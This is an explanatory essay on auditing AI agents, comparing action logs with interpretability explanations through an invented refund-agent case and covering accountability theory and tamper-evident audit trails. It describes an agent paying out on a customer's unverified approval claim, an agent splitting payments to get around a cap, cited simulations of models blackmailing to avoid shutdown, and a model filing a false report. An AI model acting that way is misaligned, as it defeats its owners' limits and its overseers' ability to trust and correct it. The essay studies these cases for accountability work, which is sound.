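# Records of what an AI system did and explanations of what its neural network computed, as evidence for audit and accountability

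## What is the difference between what a system did and what its network computed?

When an AI system causes harm, the auditors, regulators, courts or company staff who must decide who is accountable can ask for two kinds of account. The first describes what the system did, based on records, which are data the system stored while it ran about its inputs, outputs, actions, software versions and approvals. Such records are also called a log or an audit trail. The second gives a reason for what the system did, in terms of what happened inside the neural network that produced its output. That reason may come from text the network itself generates or from researchers who study its internal arithmetic.

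### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

Most current AI agents are built on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's prompt is everything it receives at one time. In a commercial product, the prompt includes the operator's instructions, company documents, earlier messages and descriptions of the available tools, along with the customer's message.

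A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ. Its output is σ(w·x + b). Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every prompt in ordinary use.

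One run of a prompt through the network, from the first layer to the last, is a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token starts out as a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

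Here h_ℓ stands for the lists of all the tokens after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the same lists halfway through the layer, after attention has added its output. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the list for one word can include information from a word forty places earlier. The MLP, a block of the kind of neurons just described, then works on each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of them, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

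### The model and the system around it

A model's computation produces only text. Even when that text reads "refund 900 dollars" in the format of a software command, another program has to read it and act on it before any money is paid. This program, called the scaffold, is ordinary software that builds the prompts, picks out the tool calls in the model's output, runs them and stores the results. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent. Recent writers often call the scaffold a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for what operates while it runs, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two phases do not stay separate in practice.

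*Context Engineering* (2026) treats the model as a component that a company can replace while keeping the agent's tools, memory and rules. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, study a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The system may also affect people who are outside all four. On their account, "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes", and much of what is taken for model performance is the performance of the whole system. They cite a coding agent whose behaviour depended materially on the commands and feedback its designers gave it, and not only on the model's weights.

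### An invented refund

The following case is invented. A shop lets an AI agent answer customers' emails and pay refunds. Its refund policy, version 12, allows the agent to pay up to 200 dollars on its own; anything above that needs a manager's approval, which the manager enters in the shop's order system. A customer writes to ask for 900 dollars back and adds the sentence "your manager has approved this". The agent pays. The limit was only a sentence in the prompt, and the refund tool had no cap of its own. (With a cap in the tool, the payment would have failed whatever the network computed.)

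Six things that someone might say about this:

- (a) The agent called the refund tool at 14:02 for 900 dollars.
- (b) Its prompt held version 12 of the policy.
- (c) The shop's records hold no approval for the refund.
- (d) The agent would not have paid had the email not contained the sentence about the manager.
- (e) The model, when asked, says it believed a manager had approved.
- (f) An internal representation of authority raised the probability of paying.

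Statement (a) is true if the scaffold sent that call at that minute. The scaffold's log can confirm this, but the payment company's entry is better evidence because neither the model nor the shop wrote it. Zhu and Cai ask more generally for checks that rely on evidence outside the model's own narrative. Statement (b) is true if the text that reached the model contained version 12, which an auditor can check by comparing the stored prompt with the policy file. A settings page that lists version 12 as current is weaker evidence, because scaffolds shorten long prompts and sometimes load old copies.

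Statement (c) is true if the approvals record has no entry for this refund, which a search can show if the record is complete. A manager may still have agreed by telephone, and the shop would have to question its managers to rule that out. All three statements rest on records, so their worth depends on how well the shop keeps its records.

Statement (d) concerns something that did not happen. No log can contain the refund that the agent would have refused, so the shop needs an experiment. It rebuilds the stored prompt, removes the sentence about the manager and runs the system again, which is called a rerun test. Since the software may draw tokens at random, a single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the agent pays in 83 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 6 of 100 without it (invented figures again). Then "would not have paid" is slightly too strong. It is more accurate to say that the sentence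 raised the chance of payment from about 6% to about 83%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models react to spacing, capitals and punctuation that a human reader would pass over. The shop should therefore also delete an unrelated sentence of similar length and check whether the payment rate changes.

Statement (e) contains two claims. The first, that the model wrote that it believed a manager had approved, can be settled from the stored conversation. The second, that it held this belief at 14:02, is much harder to settle. The model wrote the sentence in new forward passes, from a new prompt that by then contained the email, the refund and the question. A different model, given the same prompt, could well have written the same sentence without having issued the refund. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a model generates its explanation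 by the same process as its answer, with no information about that process to draw on. But Barez and colleagues list as an unproven hypothesis that a model, suitably prompted, can reach internal variables that outside observers cannot reliably recover. There is still reason for caution. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models' ratings of their own distress fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale after they used a tool whose description promised relief, although the tool did nothing for their impossible task. Statement (e) is therefore testimony, which may have some value but needs other evidence to support it.

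Statement (f) is a hypothesis about mechanism. For it to be true, some pattern in the activations must stand for something like "a person with authority has agreed", and the network must use that pattern to compute the probability of the refund call. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for calling a pattern a representation of something: it carries information about the thing, the network uses it, and it can represent the thing incorrectly. The last condition matters here because, according to the shop's records, no manager had approved anything. To check (f), researchers need the weights and activations. They have to find the pattern, weaken it while the network runs, and see whether the probability of the refund call falls.

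Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried this on a real agent with a comparable fault. The agent had to choose from a list of actions on a web page, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. A simple classifier, trained on the activations at the end of the prompt, predicted the bad actions before the model wrote anything, with a score of 0.80 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction the classifier found corrected 85% of the bad actions and spoiled 7% of the good ones. But a minor change in how the prompt presented the actions removed much of this effect, and adjusting particular components of the network corrected at most 8.9%. Aghzal and colleagues regard the explanation as partial. A result of similar quality would give (f) some support but leave open whether "authority"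 is the right name for the pattern.

Statement (d) can be true while (f) is false. The sentence about the manager might have changed the decision for a reason unrelated to authority, such as making the email look like the routine refund correspondence in the model's training text. The model's sentence about its belief would then be convincing but wrong.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual terms for this. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that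 situation. The refund agent's sentence carries the same danger, because it is what a shop assistant would say in its place.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not ask people to rate how faithful an explanation is, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model decided.

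Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the process, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. A method that is faithful on film reviews may not be faithful on refund emails.

This leaves open what a model's "reasoning process" is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an answer for mechanistic accounts, which are claims about which internal parts produced an output and how. They consider such an account faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so reproducing the model's outputs is not enough.

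### Storing every activation

If the activations set the standard, the shop could store them all. Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model in the web-page study, has 28 layers and passes 3,584 numbers per token from each layer to the next. A prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore yields about 200 million numbers in the first forward pass, not counting those inside the layers. This file is an exact record, and anyone who also has the weights can recompute the probability that the model gave to the refund call. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They also consider it a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Nobody could tell from it whether the customer's sentence counted as authorisation.

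They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to locate the gap. The first level is what task a system performs and why, the second is the algorithm and representations it uses, and the third, implementation, is how a physical device carries out the algorithm. For neural networks, researchers know practically everything about the implementation. Statement (f) is about the algorithm. To get from the implementation to the algorithm, somebody has to group the numbers, name the groups and discard the rest.

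The refund log needs no such work, because people did it beforehand. Its entry "amount: 900" is readable because a programmer decided that this field would hold a sum in dollars, and an auditor can ask that programmer what the field means. Training produced the 2,117th number in layer 19 without a label, and nobody decided what it would stand for.

Access to a network's internals matters. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that every network with feedback between its units has a counterpart without feedback that responds to inputs in the same way over any chosen stretch of time, so tests of behaviour alone cannot tell them apart. Incomplete recordings of a network's units can also fail to identify its mechanism. When one unit of a four-unit network was left out, widely different mechanisms fitted the same data.

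Yet complete access to a network does not narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and for each of these an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could implement each, which gave 159 perfect fits, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, although each passes the test used in its method.

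Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. But the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. An engineer who wants to repair the refund agent can accept rival explanations so long as each predicts the behaviour and lets engineers control it. That is not enough to settle a dispute about blame, where it may matter whether the network treated the email as an approval or merely reacted to its tone, because two explanations that both predict the payment can differ on that point.

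Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that a trained network has a single underlying explanation, and that if an account were far from the truth, it would take a kind of miracle for it to predict the activations layer by layer and remain correct under intervention. Barez and colleagues regard even a carefully verified account as the best explanation on present evidence, open to revision. Their example is research on small networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. One team published an explanation of the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

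## What does holding someone accountable require?

The shop's owner finds the 900-dollar refund in the monthly accounts and wants somebody to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a boss, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use "accountable" as loose praise meaning something like "fair" or "responsible".

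The process usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and then the forum judges. Consequences can be fines or dismissal, but Bovens also counts a veto on the decision or the bad publicity of a hearing. Some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. If the shop published every log of its agent on its website but no particular body could demand answers about them, nobody would be accountable. Good logs make a system auditable, meaning that others have enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and judge its conduct, but accountability also requires someone to do the judging.

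The agent itself is poorly suited to be the actor in this sense. It can write an apology and reply to questions, which resembles the first two stages, but it has no money, job or legal standing to lose. If the owner switched it off, no one would have answered for the loss. The people and organisations that could be held accountable are the manager who put the limit in the prompt and left the refund tool without a cap, the shop, the company that supplied the scaffold, and the developer of the model.

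Bovens calls the difficulty of finding who is responsible among so many people the problem of many hands. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision, and they have often left before anyone sees that it was a bad one. A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, make its head answer for everyone, hold any one member responsible for what the organisation did, or judge each person on their own contribution. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation because they then don't have to work out which official did what. Bovens considers individual judgement the fairest basis for punishment, but it also requires the most evidence. To blame the manager, the owner needs to know who approved version 12 of the policy, who connected the refund tool, and whether anybody had warned them.

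### What happened, what justified it and what caused it

The political scientist Johan Olsen wrote in 2015 that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and assessing conduct and the reasons given for it. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes up his formula, which contains three questions that a forum can ask separately: what happened, what justified it, and what caused it.

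The owner can learn what happened with the refund from the log and the payment company's entry. To decide whether the payment was justified, the owner has to compare it with a standard. It was wrong under the shop's policy because no manager had entered an approval, but it might have been right under consumer law if the goods were defective and the customer was owed the money. What caused the payment is a separate question, and the causes include the customer's sentence about the manager, the missing cap, and whatever the network computed when it read the email.

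Philosophers separate justification from cause by distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which move someone to do it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the service will test for it. His motive explains why he donates but doesn't justify it, because he is putting patients at risk when his own doctor could do the test.

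Babic and his co-authors argue that institutions mostly want normative reasons. An appeals judge reads the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether its reasons are sound. She may suspect that her colleague, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she does not try to find out what actually motivated him. In a footnote, they admit an exception: evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. This exception is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because once a forum has grounds to think that the stated reasons are a cover for something else, it has to ask about causes. Even then, it need not examine anyone's brain, since it would prove the bribe from bank transfers and witnesses.

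### Bryson's bank

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson applied a similar thought to AI. Bryson (2019), in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, sorts the things people mean by "explaining" a system:

| Kind of explanation | In the refund case | Where Bryson wants it |
|---|---|---|
| The human actions behind the system's release and use | Who wrote the policy, connected the tool and tested the agent | All commercial AI |
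| Changing the inputs to see what changes the output | A rerun without the sentence about the manager | Probably all AI that deals with people who did not build it |
| Logs of inputs and decisions | The stored email, prompt and tool call | Probably all AI that affects decisions about such people |
| A system built in a form that people can read | A program rule: no refund above 200 dollars without an approval on file | The vendor's choice |
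| A simpler model fitted to an opaque one | A short list of the features of emails that best predict payment | The vendor's choice |
| "Deep explanation" of what every weight does | The role of each of several billion numbers | Nowhere, because it is useless |

The last kind came up at a conference in Tallinn, where the physicist Steve Hsu argued that deep explanation is impossible because nobody can know what every weight in a deep network does. Bryson agrees but thinks it doesn't matter. People set tables without worrying about whether the molecules will hold up the plates, and auditors examine a bank's accounts without needing a map of its employees' synapses. A court could call an accountant to testify, but Bryson argues that the accountant could offer at best a simplified model of their own conduct, and only if they remembered it well, had understood it correctly at the time and told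 the truth.

She also argues that if the law holds vendors responsible for what their systems do, they can decide for themselves how much to spend on making the systems' internal workings understandable. A vendor who has to pay for damage caused by a system they can't explain has an incentive to build a simpler one.

This works well for the refund as it happened. The accounts are enough to show that the manager relied on a sentence in a prompt to protect the shop's money. That was a mistake regardless of what the model computed, so a finding about how it represented authority internally would not excuse it.

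"Useless" applies, though, only to an account of every weight. Statement (f), about a representation of authority, is much shorter, and is closer to the simpler model in Bryson's fifth row than to the map of synapses. Her bank example gives no reason to reject the statement if somebody can show it is true.

### Harm that nobody chose

People at a bank work under rules, so when money disappears, someone has usually broken a rule or written a bad one, and the accounts help to find out which. In a variant of the refund case, the tool does have a cap of 200 dollars per payment, and both the shop and its supplier have tested the agent on hundreds of emails without trouble. The customer asks for 900 dollars, and the agent makes five payments of 180. It had no instruction to split the sum. The developer did not intend to train a model that gets around limits, and nobody at the shop had thought of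 the possibility.

The log of this episode may be complete, and the owner can still recover her money if the contract makes the supplier liable for the agent's errors. Bovens's first strategy and Bryson's rule about vendors both work even if no one chose the tendency that caused the damage. Blaming an individual is harder, because it would be odd to punish the manager for a tendency that careful testing had not revealed, unless other shops had already reported it.

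Forums also want to prevent the next case. Bovens lists learning among the main purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control and the prevention of abuse of power, and learning requires some idea of what to change. The supplier can quickly forbid split payments. But the agent may split payments only when a customer claims to have a manager's approval, or it may get round any numerical limit, including the limit on stock orders, a task the shop plans to give it next month. Nobody can tell which from the accounts, because the stock orders haven't happened yet. Further tests might show which it is, as might a sound mechanistic explanation.

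In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives a general reason why the comparison with people fails here. Human minds are opaque, but in a way that is stable and similar from person to person. An auditor can ignore the tellers' synapses partly because banks have had centuries to learn how tellers steal. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden processes may lead them to act in ways no human would. Hill's extreme example is a system that converts the universe into paper clips to fulfil an instruction. A more ordinary example is a system that finds new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

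Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. The premise seems right, but it also supports remedies other than transparency. An owner who can't predict an agent may look inside it, test it more, or give it access to less money, which is often the cheapest option.

### Are ordinary reasons enough?

Others resist holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Building on this in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over an office held by a person, the norms for explanation in that office should apply to the machine unless there is a special reason against it. A town council that bans tall buildings explains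 its decision better by stating the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, in terms of what the council believed and wanted, than by scanning its members' brains in the days before the vote.

An explanation of this kind must be brief enough for the person affected to understand, and it must predict the system's decisions much better than chance. It does not have to match the system's internal process. Zerilli's example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Researchers discovered this by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour. The explanation that the classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf omits nearly everything about the network, but it is enough for anyone to reject the classification as unjustified.

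Zerilli's second condition, about prediction, makes the standard harder to meet. The refund model's statement that it believed a manager had approved is brief and uses ordinary terms. To meet the second condition, it would also have to predict that the agent pays when a customer claims approval in different words and refuses when the email says no manager knows about the request. Nobody can tell from the statement alone whether it meets this condition.

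Zerilli allows that some cases call for more. Engineers need to know how a system works to repair a malfunction. Reviewers may also know a system's reason but be unable to assess it. For example, a pattern in hospital data links asthma to better recovery from pneumonia, which makes sense only to someone who knows that doctors treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively.

One of his premises doesn't hold for agents built on language models. He thought it safe to assume good faith because the networks he wrote about, which score prisoners or classify tumours, are too simple to have deceptive motives. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations from 2025 in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, after acknowledging in writing that this was unethical. Whatever one calls the states behind such behaviour,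 an auditor can't start by assuming that an agent's stated reason is honest.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems because people tend to act in line with the reasons they have given. He accepts psychologists' findings that people sometimes invent reasons for their choices. But a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less, can expect criticism from her colleagues. Because people anticipate such criticism, they tend to make later decisions that fit their stated reasons, so even a reason that was inaccurate when given may help predict what they do next. The AI explanation systems Peters considers don't have this effect, because they describe another system's decisions and cannot change how it makes later ones. He knew of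 no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

A language model's decision and its explanation are less cleanly separated, since the same network produces both. A reason the model gives stays in the prompt and may influence the rest of that conversation. But the weights do not change, and the next customer's email starts from a fresh prompt unless the scaffold carries the reason over. By the time a dispute reaches a court, the shop may have replaced the model, whereas a human manager can be confronted with her statement a year later and dismissed or sued if it was false.

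An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate about constitutional law, suggests how to keep ordinary reasons without treating the machine as a person. If a public agency uses AI to reach a decision, it should still have to meet the usual human standard of explanation, so that it remains fully responsible and citizens can question it in plain language. On this view, Zerilli can be right about what a reason should contain, but the reason must still come from someone who can answer for it. The refund agent may therefore draft the explanation to the owner, but the manager has to sign it.

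### What a model's rationale is evidence of

Nguyen and colleagues more boldly propose treating an AI system's rationale, the reason it writes alongside a choice, as evidence for an audit. They call the system a "proxy actor", a stand-in that supplies an account but bears no moral or legal responsibility. They accept that the model may have composed the rationale after making the choice. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers without access to the processes inside the actor, so it can judge a model's rationale in the same way.

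To test the idea, they fine-tuned three open models, training them further on a small set of rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset built on Reddit discussions. They trained one version of each model on the original rules and another on inverted rules generated by a different language model. They then gave every version 100 dilemmas, such as one in which an HR assistant discovers that favouritism decided an appointment. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the rationales by type without knowing which version each came from.

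In one of the models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, 85% of the rationales from the version with inverted rules appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The original version cited safety rules or professional limits in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. Inverting the rules had less effect on a second model, which still gave moral rationales about 70% of the time, and the third often wrote incoherent answers.

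A forum can judge such rationales. In a dilemma about nepotism, the retrained LLaMA chose to report that an investigation had found no problem, and gave avoiding "reputational damage" as a reason. A supervisor can reject that as grounds for a false report without knowing anything about weights. A forum can judge the refund model's statement in the same way. Under the shop's policy, an approval counts only when a manager enters it in the order system, so a customer's word is not a good enough reason to pay 900 dollars, whether or not the model "believed" it. If the model gives the same reason in many conversations, the owner learns that it writes as though customers could vouch for their own approvals, and she can correct the prompt.

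The same experiment shows that rationales are weak evidence of what caused a model's behaviour. The original LLaMA, with no retraining, also gave self-interested reasons in 85% of cases when its prompt pushed it towards breaking norms. An auditor with only the rationales could not have told whether the training data or the prompt was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues could tell because they had set both. When the prompt demanded honesty and fairness, all three versions of LLaMA gave moral reasons every time, including the one trained on inverted rules, so a moral rationale does not prove that a model was trained on moral rules. The team also found that whether a model recognised a moral rule in its rationale did not predict whether it would follow the rule.

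They nevertheless suggest that regulators could use rationales to decide whether a failure was a technical error or a learned pattern of justification. That is a question about causes, and their own results suggest that rationales alone cannot answer it. The regulator would also need the stored prompt, the training history and a controlled comparison like theirs. The analogy with human forums is also weaker than it looks, because when a court accepts a witness's reasons at face value, the witness could usually have been cross-examined and can be punished for perjury.

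### Palliative care and organ allocation

Some disputes are about questions that an explanation of the model would not answer. Babic and colleagues argue that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of an AI system, and they give two cases based on real algorithms. The first is a neural network from Stanford that reads health records and predicts which patients will die within three to twelve months, for use in palliative care. A hospital has to decide whether to tell patients the prediction at all, given how it may affect the time they have left. Even a perfect explanation of how the network made the prediction would not help the hospital decide that.

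The second case is an algorithm that helps decide who receives scarce donor organs. People want to know whether the distribution is defensible, which depends on need, the chances of a successful transplant, expected years of life, and rules such as the exclusion of race. In the paper's hypothetical example, an allocation algorithm is simple, open and fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. It would be easy to understand, but people shouldn't trust it. The opposite example is paracetamol, which patients have trusted for decades because of trials and regulation, although scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. The paper concludes that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification.

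This is persuasive for the palliative-care case. In the organ case, however, their own examples make the justification depend on causes. They imagine a queue of 100 patients for a kidney. The first 50 are all white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 are all Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is number 57. His place seems hard to justify until the writers add that the hospital might have drawn lots. That would offer some justification, though they doubt that a lottery is the right way to allocate organs in normal times. The list of names is the same in both versions, so whether Tom has a complaint, and which one, depends on how the list was produced.

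They describe a flu outbreak with the same feature. A hospital treats the sickest patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be justified if the white patients really were sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital has to check how many of the people it turned away in each group were seriously ill. This is an inquiry into causes, and the evidence for it is in the patients' medical records.

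## How is a trustworthy record of a system's actions made?

The hospital can investigate its own triage because its staff wrote down each patient's condition at the time. An AI agent leaves such notes only if an engineer has set up software to store them, and most of what the software doesn't store is gone when the run ends. Mittelstadt calls keeping such data "traceability" in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Explanations depend on it as much as audits do, because nobody can compute an explanation of a past decision once the data are gone. For example, the shop can't do a rerun test if it never kept the refund agent's prompt.

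### What to store

The scaffold should store the customer's email, the full prompt as the model received it, the model's raw output, and every tool call with its arguments and result. If the agent looked up a help page on refunds, the scaffold should store the page's wording at that moment, since somebody may correct it later. It should also store the versions of the model and the policy, the token-sampling settings, any approvals, any failed attempts, and any tasks the agent handed to other agents.

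A log can mention every action and still omit details needed to reconstruct them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines one measure for the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and another for the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. Suppose reconstructing a refund takes four fields (tool, amount, order number and result) and the log keeps only the tool name. The log scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

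The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a draft on agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for an audit log. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

Failed attempts matter because they can change the meaning of the successful ones. In the variant of the refund case with five payments of 180 dollars, suppose the agent had first asked for 900 and been refused because of the tool's cap. If the log included only successful calls, the owner would see five refunds within the limit and miss that the agent had got around it. Information is also lost if the shop's email agent passes the request to a separate payments agent and the log covers only the payments agent. The owner can then see which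 agent paid but not who asked for the payment.

Approvals need the most care, because an agent often keeps the record of its own approvals. Zhao works through an invented case in which a company promises that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window. But the company's policy requires an approval on a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the exact attachment, and the server has no such approval. The log therefore proves only that the chat software registered a click under somebody's account. The danger is greater in the refund case, because a carelessly built scaffold might let the model fill in the approval field, writing "approved by manager" based on the customer's sentence. The order system should write that field, and the approval should name the order and the amount,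 so that a manager's approval of a 90-dollar refund can't be used for a 900-dollar one.

### Before the agent answers its first email

The manager, the supplier and the model's developer made their choices months before the refund, so a log of the run doesn't include those choices. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a record that covers a model's whole life. It includes the sources and licences of the training data, the choice of a base model, further training, evaluations, deployment, monitoring and incidents.

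In one invented example, a bank's chatbot advises a customer on mortgages. The customer follows the advice, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt template and settings it used, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered among experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

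Unlike ordinary engineering logs, the proposed record also includes human decisions. An approval entry names the person who authorised a dataset or release and the conditions they set. A waiver records who allowed an exception to a standard control, for how long and why. An attestation is a signed statement, for instance that the licences are in order. If the supplier had skipped its test of spending limits to meet a launch date, the shop's owner could learn from a waiver who accepted that risk, instead of having to rely on people's memories.

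The shop, the supplier and the developer may not want to show one another their files. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each party publish signed pointers. A pointer refers to an entry in that party's own log and includes a few harmless fields, such as a version number and a digital fingerprint of the document. The supplier can then keep its test report private, and if a court later orders it to produce the report, the fingerprint will show whether it is the same report. They have written a small open-source library that stores such entries during training and use, but they have not studied whether it helps auditors reach better conclusions.

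### The verdict and the missing field

Nian and colleagues start from the result an audit should produce, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part requires a different property of the record.

| Part of the verdict | Property it requires | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | A call to the refund tool for 900 dollars at 14:02 |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | A customer's email, one attempt, no referral to a manager |
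| ν, compliance | Policy checkability | Violates version 12 of the policy |
| r, responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The refund tool, called by the agent, which the shop had put in charge of refunds |
| σ, integrity | Evidence integrity | How well the log is protected against later changes |

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and that an audit needs all five properties. The second claim is too strong for some disputes. If the supplier's contract makes it liable for any payment above the limit, the owner needs only trustworthy evidence of the payment and the limit. The responsibility entry traces only who called whom, from the tool back to the person or organisation that started the task. It cannot show whether the manager was careless to leave the tool without a cap. Nian and colleagues use "accountability" for an auditor's ability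 to reach this verdict, which is less than Bovens's definition requires.

Their account of compliance is more useful. Checking a rule against a record can return comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). F_π is the set of fields that a rule π needs. They prove that if even one of these fields is missing from every entry in a log L that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥. This follows from their definition, under which a rule can be decided only if the recovered fields together include all of F_π.

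The shop requires a manager's approval before it pays a refund above 200 dollars. To check this, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment and the approval. The order system's complete list of approvals has no entry for this refund, so the answer is "violate". If the log format had never included an approval field and no other system stored approvals, the auditor could not tell whether a manager had approved the refund at 13:55 or had never heard of it. The rule would then be undecidable, and storing more tool calls would not help because none of them would record approvals.

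An empty field is therefore different from a missing one. In Zhao's email case, one hour of the authorisation server's log was lost in a storage migration. No approval survives for an email sent in that hour, but Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because a person may well have approved the email. The auditor should report the loss of the log as a separate failure.

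The proposition is slightly too strict if read literally. A refund of 150 dollars complies with the shop's rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount alone is enough to show compliance, even if the approval field is missing. The proposition also covers only rules that software can check, which excludes rules such as "Treat customers fairly" that have no list of required fields.

### A hash chain on four events

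An auditor also has to know that nobody changed the log afterwards. The usual method uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash h_i from the entry e_i and the previous hash h_(i−1): h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i). The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses a fixed value h_0, which is the word "GENESIS" in Ojewale and colleagues' library.

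| i | Event e_i | Stored hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, email received, asks for 900 dollars | H(h_0, e_1) |
| 2 | 14:01, prompt sent to the model, policy version 12 | H(h_1, e_2) |
| 3 | 14:02, refund tool called, amount 900 | H(h_2, e_3) |
| 4 | 14:02, payment company confirms 900 | H(h_3, e_4) |

Suppose someone at the shop later changes the amount in event 3 to 180. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value that differs from the stored h_3 and knows that something is wrong from that point on. But if the editor also changes event 4 to match, recomputes h_3 and h_4, and stores the new values, the chain verifies. The editor could also delete event 4, because the first three entries form a valid chain by themselves.

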